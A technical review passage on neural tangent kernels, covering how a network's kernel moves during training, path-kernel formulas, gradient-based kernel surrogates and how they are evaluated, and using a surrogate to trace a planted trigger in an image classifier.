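All three runs learn the same function. With $A = 10$, a small change in $w$ changes the output enough, so the kernel hardly changes and training is lazy. With $A = 0.1$, $w$ has to grow a lot, and the kernel adapts to the target.

A kernel fixed at initialisation cannot reproduce this adaptation, because it is the same whichever coordinate is the target.

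### Measuring the movement

To find out how far the kernels of practical networks move, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked several networks through training, mainly a 20-layer image network called ResNet20. They treated each Gram matrix as one long list of numbers and defined the distance between two kernels as one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists:

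$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KK'^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KK^\top)}\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K'K'^\top)}}.$$

This distance is zero when one kernel is a positive multiple of the other. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), the kernel changed quickly during the first few epochs, or passes through the training data, and then kept changing at a low, roughly constant speed. Standard training lowers the learning rate in stages, which could by itself slow the change, but a run with a constant learning rate gave the same pattern.

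Fort and colleagues also copied the network at different points in training and trained the copies on differently shuffled data. Copies made at the very start ended in separate low-error regions, with a barrier of higher error along the straight line between them in parameter space. For copies made after two or three epochs, this barrier had almost disappeared. The kernel's rate of change fell over the same period, so the kernel changed fastest while random differences in data order could still change which solution training reached.

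Another experiment tested whether the changed kernel was more useful. Fort and colleagues trained the full network for some number of epochs, replaced it with its first-order expansion at the current parameters, and then trained only that linear model. Switching after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as training the full network for all 200. However, the expansion includes the function the network has already learned, so a late switch would do well even with a mediocre kernel. Judging the kernel alone requires fitting a new predictor with it from scratch.

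The experiments also tested whether the network stayed out of the lazy regime because of large training steps. If so, ordinary training at a very low learning rate should have matched linear training. Ordinary training still did better when the switch came in the first few epochs, but the difference disappeared for later switches. A nearly fixed kernel therefore described slow training well only after the early changes.

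### Fitting new predictors with the old and new kernels

Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, fitted new predictors from scratch using the "after kernel", which is the empirical NTK at the end of training or at a chosen point during it. Each predictor was a hard-margin support vector machine, a kernel machine that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The tasks were telling apart two pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST and telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The networks had about 100,000 parameters, and Long averaged the results over ten runs.

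For fully connected networks on the digits and a convolutional network on cats and dogs, the after kernel gave much lower test error than the initial kernel. For the convolutional network on the digits, the initial kernel was already good, which left little room for improvement. Most of the improvement came within a few epochs. For quite a while afterwards, the support vector machine was more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel, but the network eventually caught up. Long interprets this to mean that the network learns the kernel first and the classifier second.

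Long also found that training made the kernels of convolutional networks more sensitive to an image's overall layout. Swapping the top-left and bottom-right quarters of an image, which disrupts its layout but leaves its local texture mostly intact, changed the gradient features more after training than before. Higher learning rates produced better kernels even when all the networks had reached the same training error. Training on randomly shifted and rotated images improved accuracy but did not make the kernel less sensitive to shifts and rotations.

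Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how test error falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows, because a comparison at one dataset size can't show whether more data would close the gap between a kernel and a network. Test error often falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ means that it falls faster as data is added. They trained a convolutional network to separate dogs from horses in synthetic CIFAR-like images, and fitted its kernels to the same data with the same optimiser settings. The last column below gives the increase in data needed to halve the error, calculated from each exponent.

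| Predictor | Exponent $\beta$ | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK before training | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |

The network's advantage therefore grows with the dataset. It also persisted across changes in width and learning rate. The exponent was 0.276 for a network a quarter as wide and 0.279 for one sixteen times as wide. Tripling the learning rate gave an exponent of 0.333, and dividing it by ten gave 0.262.

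Since the network and the infinite-width NTK must agree at infinite width, a wide enough network should lose this advantage. Vyas and colleagues saw this begin with 4,000 training examples. Widening the network first lowered its error, but widening it further made it lazier, which raised the error towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The rise was clearer in a second task, classifying photographed house-number digits as odd or even, where a smaller training set let them test wider networks.

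Kernels taken after training did better. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on $n$ examples, extracted its kernel and fitted that kernel to the same $n$ examples. The kernel's error closely followed the network's at every dataset size. Fitting the kernel to $n$ new examples gave similar results, so it had not merely stored the original labels. Training the network on more data also improved its kernel. When they took kernels from networks trained on between 1,000 and about a million examples and fitted each one to just 500, the error fell as the network's training set grew.

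But no single after kernel matched the network's exponent. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 examples had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. These are lower than the untrained kernel's 0.185, but a lower exponent didn't mean a worse kernel. The 64,000-example kernel had lower error than the 16,000-example one despite its lower exponent. The exponents are probably low because these kernels already contain most of what could be learned from a small dataset, so the first few thousand examples add little. Matching the network at every dataset size requires a new kernel for each size, and getting each one requires training the network.

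Vyas and colleagues also disputed that the kernel settles down early. They took kernels from successive points in training, fitted each to the whole training set, and plotted test error against training time on logarithmic axes. The kernel was almost constant for about 140 batches, or half an epoch, during which the network behaved like its initial kernel. The kernel's test error then fell along a roughly straight line until the network fitted more than 95% of its training data. This is compatible with the measurements of Fort and colleagues, because an error that falls by the same proportion with each doubling of training time appears to fall quickly and then slowly on a linear time axis. A kernel taken after five epochs may therefore already be good, but it will still miss a substantial part of what the network learns later.

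Some theory now uses the final kernel too. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between a model's training error and its expected error on newly measured targets at the same inputs. NTK analyses normally use gradients at the starting parameters, but this bound uses gradients at the trained parameters, along with the curvature of the training objective. The bound is smaller when those gradients form a few tight clusters.

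### The feature learning gap

Since a kernel can move without becoming more useful, Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, separate how much a representation changes from how much the change helps. They measure the benefit by the feature learning gap, the test error of kernel regression with the network's NTK minus the test error of the network itself, when both learn from $m$ examples:

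$$\Delta(m) = \mathcal{E}_{\text{NTK}}(m) - \mathcal{E}_{\text{network}}(m).$$

A positive gap means the network has learned something useful that the fixed kernel lacks. On CIFAR-10, the NTK of a wide residual network performed about as well as the network up to about 10,000 training examples. On staircase functions, which build up complicated terms from simpler ones, the kernel fell behind after about 1,000 examples, and the network's error became orders of magnitude smaller. A surrogate based on the initial kernel could therefore look adequate in a small pilot study and fail on the full dataset.

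Göring and colleagues then compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones, from which nothing general can be learned. On CIFAR-10, the kernel's movement did not distinguish between the two. On staircase functions, true labels produced more movement once there were about 3,000 training examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference with almost no effect on test error. This can happen because, as in the two-layer model above, the output scale affects how far the parameters must move even when the final function is the same. Kernel movement is therefore good evidence that training was not lazy, but little evidence of whether the network learned anything useful.

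### Why a fixed kernel can need far more data

Sparse parities give a short proof that a fixed kernel can need a very large amount of data. Let each input have $d$ coordinates, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the target be the product of $k$ of these coordinates, such as $x_1x_2x_3$. For $d = 100$ and $k = 3$ there are 161,700 possible targets, one for each choice of three coordinates. Each target has a mean square of 1, and the product of any two different targets averages to zero, so they are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of functions.

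Kernel regression on $N$ examples always predicts with a sum $\sum_i\alpha_ik(x,x_i)$. Its predictions therefore lie in the space $V$ spanned by the $N$ functions $k(\cdot,x_i)$, which depends on the training inputs but not on the targets. Write $\chi_S$ for the parity of the coordinates in the set $S$, and $P$ for projection onto $V$. Even with the best possible weights, the mean squared error is at least $1 - \lVert P\chi_S\rVert^2$. Because the parities are perpendicular, the values of $\lVert P\chi_S\rVert^2$ add up to at most the dimension of $V$, which is at most $N$. Averaging over all $\binom{d}{k}$ parities gives

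$$\text{average error} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{N}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

The NTK of a standard fully connected network treats all input coordinates alike, so by symmetry the bound holds for each parity when averaged over random training sets. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and halving that error takes at least 80,850 examples for $k = 3$ and almost two million for $k = 4$. Far fewer examples are enough to identify the target. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong parities, so for $k = 3$ an exhaustive search would almost always find the right one from 25 examples.

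The kernel's eigenvalues give another way to see the problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, review how a kernel splits into fixed patterns $\psi_j$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$,

$$k(x,x') = \sum_j\lambda_j\,\psi_j(x)\psi_j(x').$$

If every input has similarity 1 with itself, the kernel's eigenvalues add up to 1. A kernel that treats all coordinates alike must give all 161,700 three-way parities the same eigenvalue, so each gets at most 1/161,700. Training fits patterns with small eigenvalues last, so it fits these parities very late.

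This shows only that the fixed kernel does badly. A network might not do better, because gradient descent also has trouble with a pure parity. For a neuron whose input weights are near zero, the gradient for weight $w_j$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_j$. When $y = x_1x_2x_3$, this average is zero for every $j$, so the gradient doesn't indicate which coordinates matter.

A staircase function such as $y = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ provides the missing signal in stages. Consider one neuron with a smooth nonlinearity $s$ and a non-zero bias:

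1. The average of $y\,x_j$ is 1 for $j = 1$ and 0 for every other coordinate, so $w_1$ grows first.
2. The neuron's slope $\dot s$ now varies with $x_1$. The gradient for $w_2$ therefore includes the average of $y\,x_1x_2$, which is 1, and $w_2$ grows.
3. The slope now varies with the product $x_1x_2$ as well, so the gradient for $w_3$ includes the average of $y\,x_1x_2x_3$, and $w_3$ grows.

With 100 examples and 100 coordinates, sampling noise in the first set of averages has a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with a signal of 1, so the first step needs few examples. This sketch ignores the interactions between neurons, but it shows how each learned feature makes the next one easier to find. The simpler terms don't help the fixed kernel, and the bound still applies to the three-way term. With 10,000 examples, the kernel's average error is at least 0.94, compared with 3 for always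 predicting zero. Göring and colleagues report many other families of functions for which kernels need a polynomial or even exponential number of examples, while networks need a linear number or a polynomial of lower degree.

### The path kernel

There is also a formula that follows the kernel as it moves. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived it by adding up the changes in the output over the whole of training. Let $f_t$ be the network's function at time $t$, and $g_i(t)$ the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example $i$, which for half the squared error is just $f_t(x_i) - y_i$. Then

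$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d\theta}{dt} &= -\sum_i g_i(t)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_i),\\
\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} &= -\sum_i g_i(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i),\\
f_T(x) &= f_0(x) - \sum_i\int_0^T g_i(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt\\
&= f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i(x)\,K(x,x_i).
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines are the earlier gradient-flow equations, now for any differentiable loss, and the third integrates over time. The last line defines the path kernel as the total similarity over training,

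$$K(x,x') = \int_0^T\Theta_t(x,x')\,dt,$$

and $a_i(x)$ as whatever weight makes each term come out right. It is minus the average of $g_i(t)$ over training, with each moment weighted by the similarity between $x$ and $x_i$ at that moment. The derivation does not assume a wide network or a constant kernel. It does assume infinitely small steps.

The weights $a_i(x)$ depend on the new input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. To see why, suppose training has two stages of equal length. One example has a large error in the first stage ($-g_i = 1$) and a small one in the second ($-g_i = 0.1$). Two new inputs have the same total similarity to this example, but it is divided differently between the stages.

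| New input | Similarity in stage 1 | Similarity in stage 2 | Path kernel | Contribution to the prediction | Weight $a_i(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The example has a path kernel similarity of 3 to both inputs, but it contributes almost twice as much to the prediction for A as to the prediction for the other input, so a single fixed weight cannot produce both contributions.

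### Finite steps and random batches

Real training takes finite steps, and the gradient changes along each one. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, made the formula exact for this case. In step $s$, the optimiser computes the training gradients at the current parameters $\theta_s$ and then moves in a straight line to $\theta_{s+1}$. The training gradients therefore stay fixed during the step, while the gradient at the new input must be averaged along the line. With learning rate $\eta$, the output changes by exactly

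$$f_{s+1}(x) - f_s(x) = -\eta\sum_i g_{i,s}\left(\int_0^1\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s + u(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)}(x)\,du\right)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s}(x_i).$$

A kernel must be symmetric, but this expression is not, because it treats new inputs and training inputs differently. Bell and colleagues restored the symmetry by labeling each input as training or new and using that label to select the gradient. Each training step then gives a valid kernel machine, and the trained network is the sum of these machines.

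Combining them into a single machine requires each example to keep the same weight at every step. Bell and colleagues achieve this for classifiers trained with cross-entropy by treating the final conversion from logits to log-probabilities as part of the network. The loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its slope with respect to that output is always −1. They also set the final layer's starting weights to zero, so the initial output is the same for every input. The construction fails if the loss is squared error or includes the conversion to log-probabilities.

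Domingos's formula keeps each training example's changing error in the weights. With fixed weights, that error moves into the kernel, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct class. The resulting kernel measures both how similar two inputs are and how poorly the network fitted the training example at each step.

In a small three-class problem, the formula matched the network's outputs to within numerical precision. For a convolutional network on MNIST, Bell and colleagues had to save the parameters at every training step and evaluate the new input's gradient at 200 points along each step. With only one point per step, as in earlier versions of the path kernel, the predictions visibly differed from the network's.

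In the three-class problem, the kernel's values did not follow the ordinary distance between inputs. Training examples near the boundary between classes received slightly more weight than others in their class, probably because they kept producing errors late in training. When Bell and colleagues used the kernel in a Gaussian process, the uncertainty fell in most directions as inputs moved away from the training data, but a user who wanted warnings about unfamiliar inputs would need it to rise.

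Most networks learn from random batches, often with optimisers that average or rescale past gradients. The exact construction can cover such methods for a particular run if someone records every step. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, instead describe the average over the random choice of batches. They approximate training by a continuous random process $Z_t$ and show that, after $k$ steps of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$,

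$$\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)] = f_0(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^{k\eta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i(t)\,\Theta_{Z_t}(x,x_i)\,dt\right] + O(\eta).$$

The final term means that the error shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, for a fixed total training time $k\eta$.

Other optimisers change how the formula measures similarity. Momentum adds a decaying average of past gradients to each step, so the formula compares the new input's current gradient with training gradients from earlier steps, giving exponentially less weight to older ones. RMSprop divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so parameters with large recent gradients count for less in the inner product. Adam combines both changes. With RMSprop and Adam, a training example can also influence a prediction by changing how the other examples' gradients are rescaled, and the example's own term does not include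 this effect.

These results apply to the expected output, so they do not give the breakdown for one trained network. The proofs also require smooth activations. Guo and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work because training may repeatedly cross the points where a ReLU switches on or off and the gradient jumps.

### Are trained networks kernel machines?

Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, which store the training data and compare new inputs with it. He argued that this makes network weights much easier to interpret and casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations.

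The general formula does not support such a strong conclusion. Domingos acknowledges that the weights depend on the new input, but argues that they play a similar role to the weights of an ordinary kernel machine. But without further restrictions, any function can take this form. For example, one could set $a_1(x) = f(x)/K(x,x_1)$ wherever the kernel is non-zero and set every other weight to zero. The path kernel's weights are informative because they come from training, not because the formula looks like a kernel machine.

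The argument against learned representations has a similar weakness. Domingos describes the features as gradients of a predefined function. The architecture is fixed in advance, but training determines the parameters at which the gradients are evaluated. The path kernel therefore depends on the training targets, so the parity bound, which requires a kernel chosen without them, does not apply. If a network learns a staircase function from far fewer examples than any fixed symmetric kernel needs, it has learned a useful representation, whether one describes it through its activations or its path kernel.

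As a surrogate, the formula also does not simplify the network. Computing it requires training the network first and recording the parameters along the way. For 50,000 images and 200 epochs, it has ten million terms, one for each use of an image. Each term is an inner product of gradients with one entry per network parameter. The formula holds equally for a network that has memorised shuffled labels, so it cannot by itself explain why another network generalises.

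The best defence of the formula is that it records how each training example contributed. The quantity

$$-\int_0^T g_i(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

is the total amount by which example $i$ moved the output at $x$, and these amounts add up exactly to the difference between the final and initial outputs. This holds whether or not the weights depend on $x$, and it gives a precise answer to a question that the network's final parameters alone cannot settle. With finite steps the shares are slightly less definite. Bell and colleagues note that other paths between successive parameter settings give the same total output, but a different path can divide that total differently among the examples in a step.

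This kind of contribution from a training example differs from the effect of leaving the example out, as it does in an ordinary kernel machine. Here they differ because the network would have followed a different path in training without the example, and the remaining examples would have had different errors and gradients.

A surrogate that used only the kernel from the end of training would take less computation. It is a promising candidate because Vyas and colleagues found that this kernel, refitted to the same data, has about the same error as the network. Their predictions could still differ, since two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20%.

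## Fitting a kernel machine to a trained network's gradients

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) built kernel machines from the gradients of trained networks and compared each machine with its network on individual inputs.

### From gradients to a surrogate

The method applies to a classifier with $C$ classes, $P$ parameters and $N$ training examples. The network's logit for class $c$ is $F^c(x)$, and $g^c(x)$ is the gradient of that logit with respect to all parameters, evaluated after training.

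1. Compute $g^c(x_i)$ for every training example and every class.
2. Combine the gradients into one similarity score $\kappa(x_i,x_j)$ for each pair of examples, which gives an $N\times N$ Gram matrix.
3. Treat an example's $N$ similarities as its input features, and fit a linear classifier to the training labels.
4. For a new input $x$, compute its similarity to each training example and then the surrogate's logits,

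$$S(x) = W\kappa(x,X) + b.$$

5. Convert these logits to probabilities and compare them with the network's.

Here $\kappa(x,X)$ is the list of $N$ similarities, $W$ has one row per class and one column per training example, and $b$ holds one constant per class. The fit minimises cross-entropy, so the weights come from an iterative optimiser rather than the closed-form solution of kernel ridge regression.

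The classifier in step 3 learns from the true labels, not from the network's outputs, so the network affects the surrogate only through the kernel. If the surrogate and the network agree more than two accurate classifiers would because of their accuracy alone, the extra agreement must come from the gradients.

### Which gradients to compare

A network with $C$ logits has $C$ gradients for each input, so the full empirical NTK gives a $C\times C$ table for each pair of inputs:

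$$\Theta^{cc'}(x_i,x_j) = g^c(x_i)\cdot g^{c'}(x_j).$$

(The published paper misprints the second input as $x_i$.) For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, the complete matrix has 500,000 rows and 500,000 columns. It takes up more than 1.8 terabytes (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022, *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*), so practical surrogates need something smaller.

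The trace NTK keeps only the products that compare a class with itself, adds them up and normalises the result:

$$\kappa_{\text{trace}}(x_i,x_j) = \frac{\sum_c g^c(x_i)\cdot g^c(x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert g^c(x_i)\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert g^c(x_j)\rVert^2}}.$$

This is equivalent to concatenating each input's $C$ gradients into one vector and taking the cosine similarity between two inputs' vectors. Every input then has similarity 1 with itself, and an example with unusually large gradients cannot dominate the others.

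The pseudo-NTK adds up the logits before taking the gradient, so it needs only one gradient per input:

$$\kappa_{\text{pseudo}}(x_i,x_j) = \frac1C\Big(\sum_c g^c(x_i)\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_c g^c(x_j)\Big).$$

Multiplying this out gives the sum in the trace kernel plus all the products between different classes. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that these cross-class products become negligible in wide, fully connected ReLU networks with random weights. In these networks, the pseudo-NTK's relative error in approximating the full kernel shrinks as one over the square root of the width. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, and in their experiments the cross-class products of most practical networks were far from negligible. Even so, when they used the pseudo-NTK and the full kernel for regression on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two kernels' predictions became more alike as the network trained.

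The pseudo-NTK has a further drawback for classifiers. It uses the gradient of the sum of the logits, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradient of the sum can still be informative, because the sum depends on the same hidden layers as the differences.

Random projection makes either kernel easier to compute by shortening the gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix with $K$ rows, where $K$ is much smaller than $P$. After rescaling, inner products between the shortened vectors are correct on average, and the typical error in a cosine is on the order of $1/\sqrt K$. Engel and colleagues used $K = 10{,}240$, which gives an error of about 0.01. For ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, this shortens each gradient from about 11 million numbers to about ten thousand.

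The last-layer kernel, also called the conjugate kernel, is the cosine between the final hidden layer's activations $h(x)$ and $h(x')$, so computing it requires no gradients. Since each logit has the form $F^c(x) = v_c\cdot h(x) + \beta_c$, its gradient with respect to the weights $v_c$ is $h(x)$. The inner product of last-layer activations is therefore the part of the trace kernel's sum that comes from the network's final weights. The related embedding kernel sums inner products of activations from several layers.

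The table gives the number of operations needed to build each Gram matrix, excluding those used to run the network, and the times Engel and colleagues report for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Kernel | What it compares | Main cost | Time for ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full empirical NTK | $C$ gradients, every pair of classes | $N^2C^2P$ | – |
| Trace | $C$ gradients, matching classes only | $N^2CP$ | 389 hours |
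| Pseudo | 1 summed gradient | $N^2P$ | – |
| Projected trace | $C$ shortened gradients | $N^2CK + NCKP$ | 1.12 hours |
| Projected pseudo | 1 shortened gradient | $N^2K + NKP$ | 7.4 minutes |
| Last-layer | Activations of one layer | $N^2\times$ layer width | – |

For BERT-base, a language model with roughly ten times as many parameters, the three times were 1,200 hours, 22 minutes and 12 minutes. The gap between the trace kernel and its projected version is probably exaggerated, because Engel and colleagues later judged their layer-by-layer computation of the trace kernel inefficient. They recommend the projected trace kernel when there are few classes. This kernel requires more computation as the number of classes grows, so the projected pseudo kernel may be the only feasible choice for a network with very many outputs.

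### Measuring agreement

ResNet18 misclassified 693 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (93.07% accuracy), and the surrogate built from its trace kernel misclassified 721 (0.28 percentage points lower). The two models could disagree on anywhere from 28 to 1,414 images, depending on how much their errors overlap.

A surrogate can also imitate its network poorly by being more accurate than the network. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) cites growing evidence that the kernel of a trained network often outperforms the network. A kernel machine that is three percentage points more accurate than its network must disagree with it on at least 3% of inputs.

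Engel and colleagues therefore used Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. It considers every pair of test inputs and checks whether the network and the surrogate put the two in the same order, here by the probability given to the correct class. With $A$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{A-D}{A+D}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if the two orderings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The share of pairs in the same order in both is $(1+\tau)/2$.

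They applied the measure to trace-kernel surrogates for eight combinations of network and dataset. Four used two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 100 networks each. Another used BERT-base, fine-tuned (trained further from existing weights) to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

| Network and dataset | Network accuracy (%) | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's (points) | $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order (%) |
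|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two-class MNIST | 99.64 | +0.03 | 0.708 | 85 |
| Convolutional, two-class MNIST | 98.4 | −0.2 | 0.857 | 93 |
| Convolutional, two-class CIFAR | 94.94 | −2.1 | 0.711 | 86 |
| Convolutional, two-class Fashion-MNIST | 97.95 | −2.2 | 0.882 | 94 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.07 | −0.28 | 0.776 | 89 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 93.33 | −0.29 | 0.786 | 89 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93.91 | −0.4 | 0.700 | 85 |
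| BERT-base, grammaticality | 83.4 | −0.1 | 0.78 | 89 |

Accuracy is a poor predictor of rank correlation. The Fashion-MNIST surrogates lost the most accuracy but had the highest correlation, while the fully connected MNIST surrogates matched their networks' accuracy but had nearly the lowest correlation.

Interpreting a $\tau$ of 0.7 requires knowing what two unrelated models would score. Suppose two independent models of a balanced two-class task are almost always right, and each ranks the inputs by its probability for the first class. Half of all pairs contain one input from each class, and both models order these correctly. In the other half, both inputs come from the same class and the models' orderings agree only by chance, so $\tau$ is about 0.5. Engel and colleagues use this example to argue against Pearson's correlation, which would be close to 1.

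They say they ranked by the probability of the correct class, which removes the effect because accurate models then give high values to examples from both classes. But the two-class image networks have a single output, the probability of one fixed class. If the ranking used that output, the networks' scores of around 0.71 should be compared with 0.5, not 0.

Rank correlation can also make a surrogate look worse than it is. An accurate classifier gives most inputs a probability close to 1, and swapping the order of two inputs at 0.9990 and 0.9995 lowers $\tau$ as much as swapping two at 0.2 and 0.9. Because $\tau$ depends only on the order of the probabilities, a surrogate could order every pair correctly and still be systematically overconfident. To recover the network's values, Engel and colleagues used half of the test set to fit an increasing, usually S-shaped curve from the surrogate's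 outputs to the network's, then checked it on the other half.

They also report how often the two models make the same mistake, measured as the number of inputs that both put in the same wrong class divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. This ratio is 0.75 for ResNet18 and the trace kernel. Combined with the error counts, it implies the two models chose different classes on only about 200 of the 10,000 test images. This is much closer agreement than one might expect from a $\tau$ of 0.776.

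The two measures can rank kernels in opposite orders:

| Kernel | ResNet18: $\tau$ | ResNet18: shared mistakes | BERT: $\tau$ | BERT: shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Trace without normalisation | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Embedding | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
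| Last-layer | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The paper gives 0.78 for BERT's trace kernel in one place and 0.81 in another. Every surrogate in the table came within 0.6 points of its network's accuracy, so accuracy would not have distinguished them.

On BERT, the last-layer kernel has the highest agreement on mistakes, 0.91, but a rank correlation of only 0.52. That is about as low as the rank correlation of the trace kernel without normalisation, which is uncertain by about 0.1. By these figures, the last-layer surrogate disagreed with the network's verdict on about 16 of the 1,049 test sentences, and the trace surrogate on about 69. The last-layer kernel is better for reproducing the network's verdicts, and the trace kernel is better for reproducing how the network ranks sentences by confidence.

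In *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression* (2023), Qadeer, Engel and colleagues also found the last-layer kernel competitive. It was only marginally worse than the NTK, and sometimes better, at fitting smooth functions and at classification. These results are about task performance, so they don't contradict the weak rank correlation on BERT.

Engel and colleagues found that fitting the surrogate to the network's own outputs instead of the true labels lowered the trace kernel's correlation from 0.776 to 0.44 on ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.50 on BERT. They suggest that fitting to the true labels works better because the network and the surrogate then solve the same optimisation problem. This can't be the whole explanation, because the projected pseudo kernel's correlation on ResNet18 rose from 0.407 to 0.67 with the same change.

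### Splitting a logit among training examples

As with any kernel machine, the surrogate's logit for class $c$ splits exactly into contributions from the training examples:

$$A_i^c(x) = W_{ci}\,\kappa(x,x_i) + \frac{b_c}{N}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^N A_i^c(x) = S^c(x).$$

The second term divides the whole constant $b_c$ evenly among the examples. For example, when the new image looks like a car, training images of cars usually raise the "car" logit and lower the logits of the other classes.

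These sums can show how an odd mistake arises, at least in the surrogate. ResNet18 classified a picture of an inflatable boat as a frog. In the trace surrogate, cat images contributed the most to their own class's logit, but images from other classes subtracted so much from the cat logit that the frog logit ended up highest. A list of the most similar training images would not reveal this, because the result depended on negative contributions from other classes.

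Another picture, of a horse in front of a trailer, shows the risk of relying on such an account. The network classified it as "horse", with "truck" a close second, but the trace surrogate classified it as "truck". The contributions still add up exactly to the surrogate's output, which here differs from the network's.

Engel and colleagues found no case where a few training examples dominated a logit. In their plots of the trace kernel's contributions, the average for each class lay within the middle half of the individual values, so the total came from thousands of small contributions. They conclude that showing a user only the few training images with the highest contributions can be misleading. This counts against the common practice of explaining a prediction by its most similar training examples.

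The finding describes the surrogate, however, and partly results from how they built it. They attribute the even spread to the cosine normalisation, since the distributions looked different for kernels without it. The weights may not be unique either. The projected pseudo kernel represents each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10,240 features, so its Gram matrix $K$ has at least 39,760 independent directions $v$ with $Kv = 0$. For any such $v$, the vector $\sum_i v_i\,\phi(x_i)$ has squared length $v^\top K v = 0$, so $\sum_i v_i\,\kappa(x,x_i) = 0$ for every input $x$. Adding $v$ to a row of $W$ therefore changes the contributions without changing any output. The fitting method determines which of these equivalent solutions the user sees.

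A different fitting method can produce sparse explanations. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) uses a surrogate based on support vector machines, which gives non-zero weights to only some training examples, the support vectors. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a single setting controlled the number of support vectors, and training took longer when there were fewer. Whoever builds the surrogate therefore partly decides whether an explanation includes a few examples or thousands.

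### Tracing a backdoor

Contributions are hard to check because nobody knows the true reasons for most predictions. With a planted backdoor, the cause is known. Engel and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which a tenth of the training images had a yellow square added and their labels changed to "deer". The network then classified nearly any image with a yellow square as a deer.

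To trace this behaviour to its source, they used each kernel to find the five training images most similar to each test image, with or without a square. They flagged the test image if at least three of these were poisoned. Precision is the share of flagged images that had a square, and recall is the share of images with a square that were flagged. The table also shows how well each kernel's surrogate matched the network on clean and poisoned test images.

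| Kernel | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | $\tau$, clean | $\tau$, poisoned | Accuracy gap on poisoned images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.643 | 0.569 | +0.09 |
| Trace without normalisation | 99.99 | 99.97 | 0.344 | 0.125 | +0.13 |
| Projected trace | 99.99 | 99.97 | 0.565 | 0.418 | +1.3 |
| Projected pseudo | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.554 | 0.665 | −1.3 |
| Embedding | 99.71 | 100.00 | 0.430 | 0.261 | −13.98 |
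| Last-layer | 1.65 | 50.61 | 0.552 | 0.454 | −81.25 |

Every kernel except the last-layer one separated clean from poisoned images almost perfectly. The last-layer figures must contain an error, because a recall of 51% implies a precision of at least 34% when the test set has equal numbers of clean and poisoned images. Whichever figure is wrong, this kernel did far worse than the others.

The detection result has limited scope. The method requires a list of the poisoned training images, so it can only trace attacks that are already known. The trigger was also conspicuous and identical in every image. The detector uses only the kernel's similarities, not the fitted weights, so its success does not show that the surrogate follows the network. For example, the unnormalised trace kernel detected almost every poisoned image, although its surrogate had a rank correlation of just 0.125 on them.

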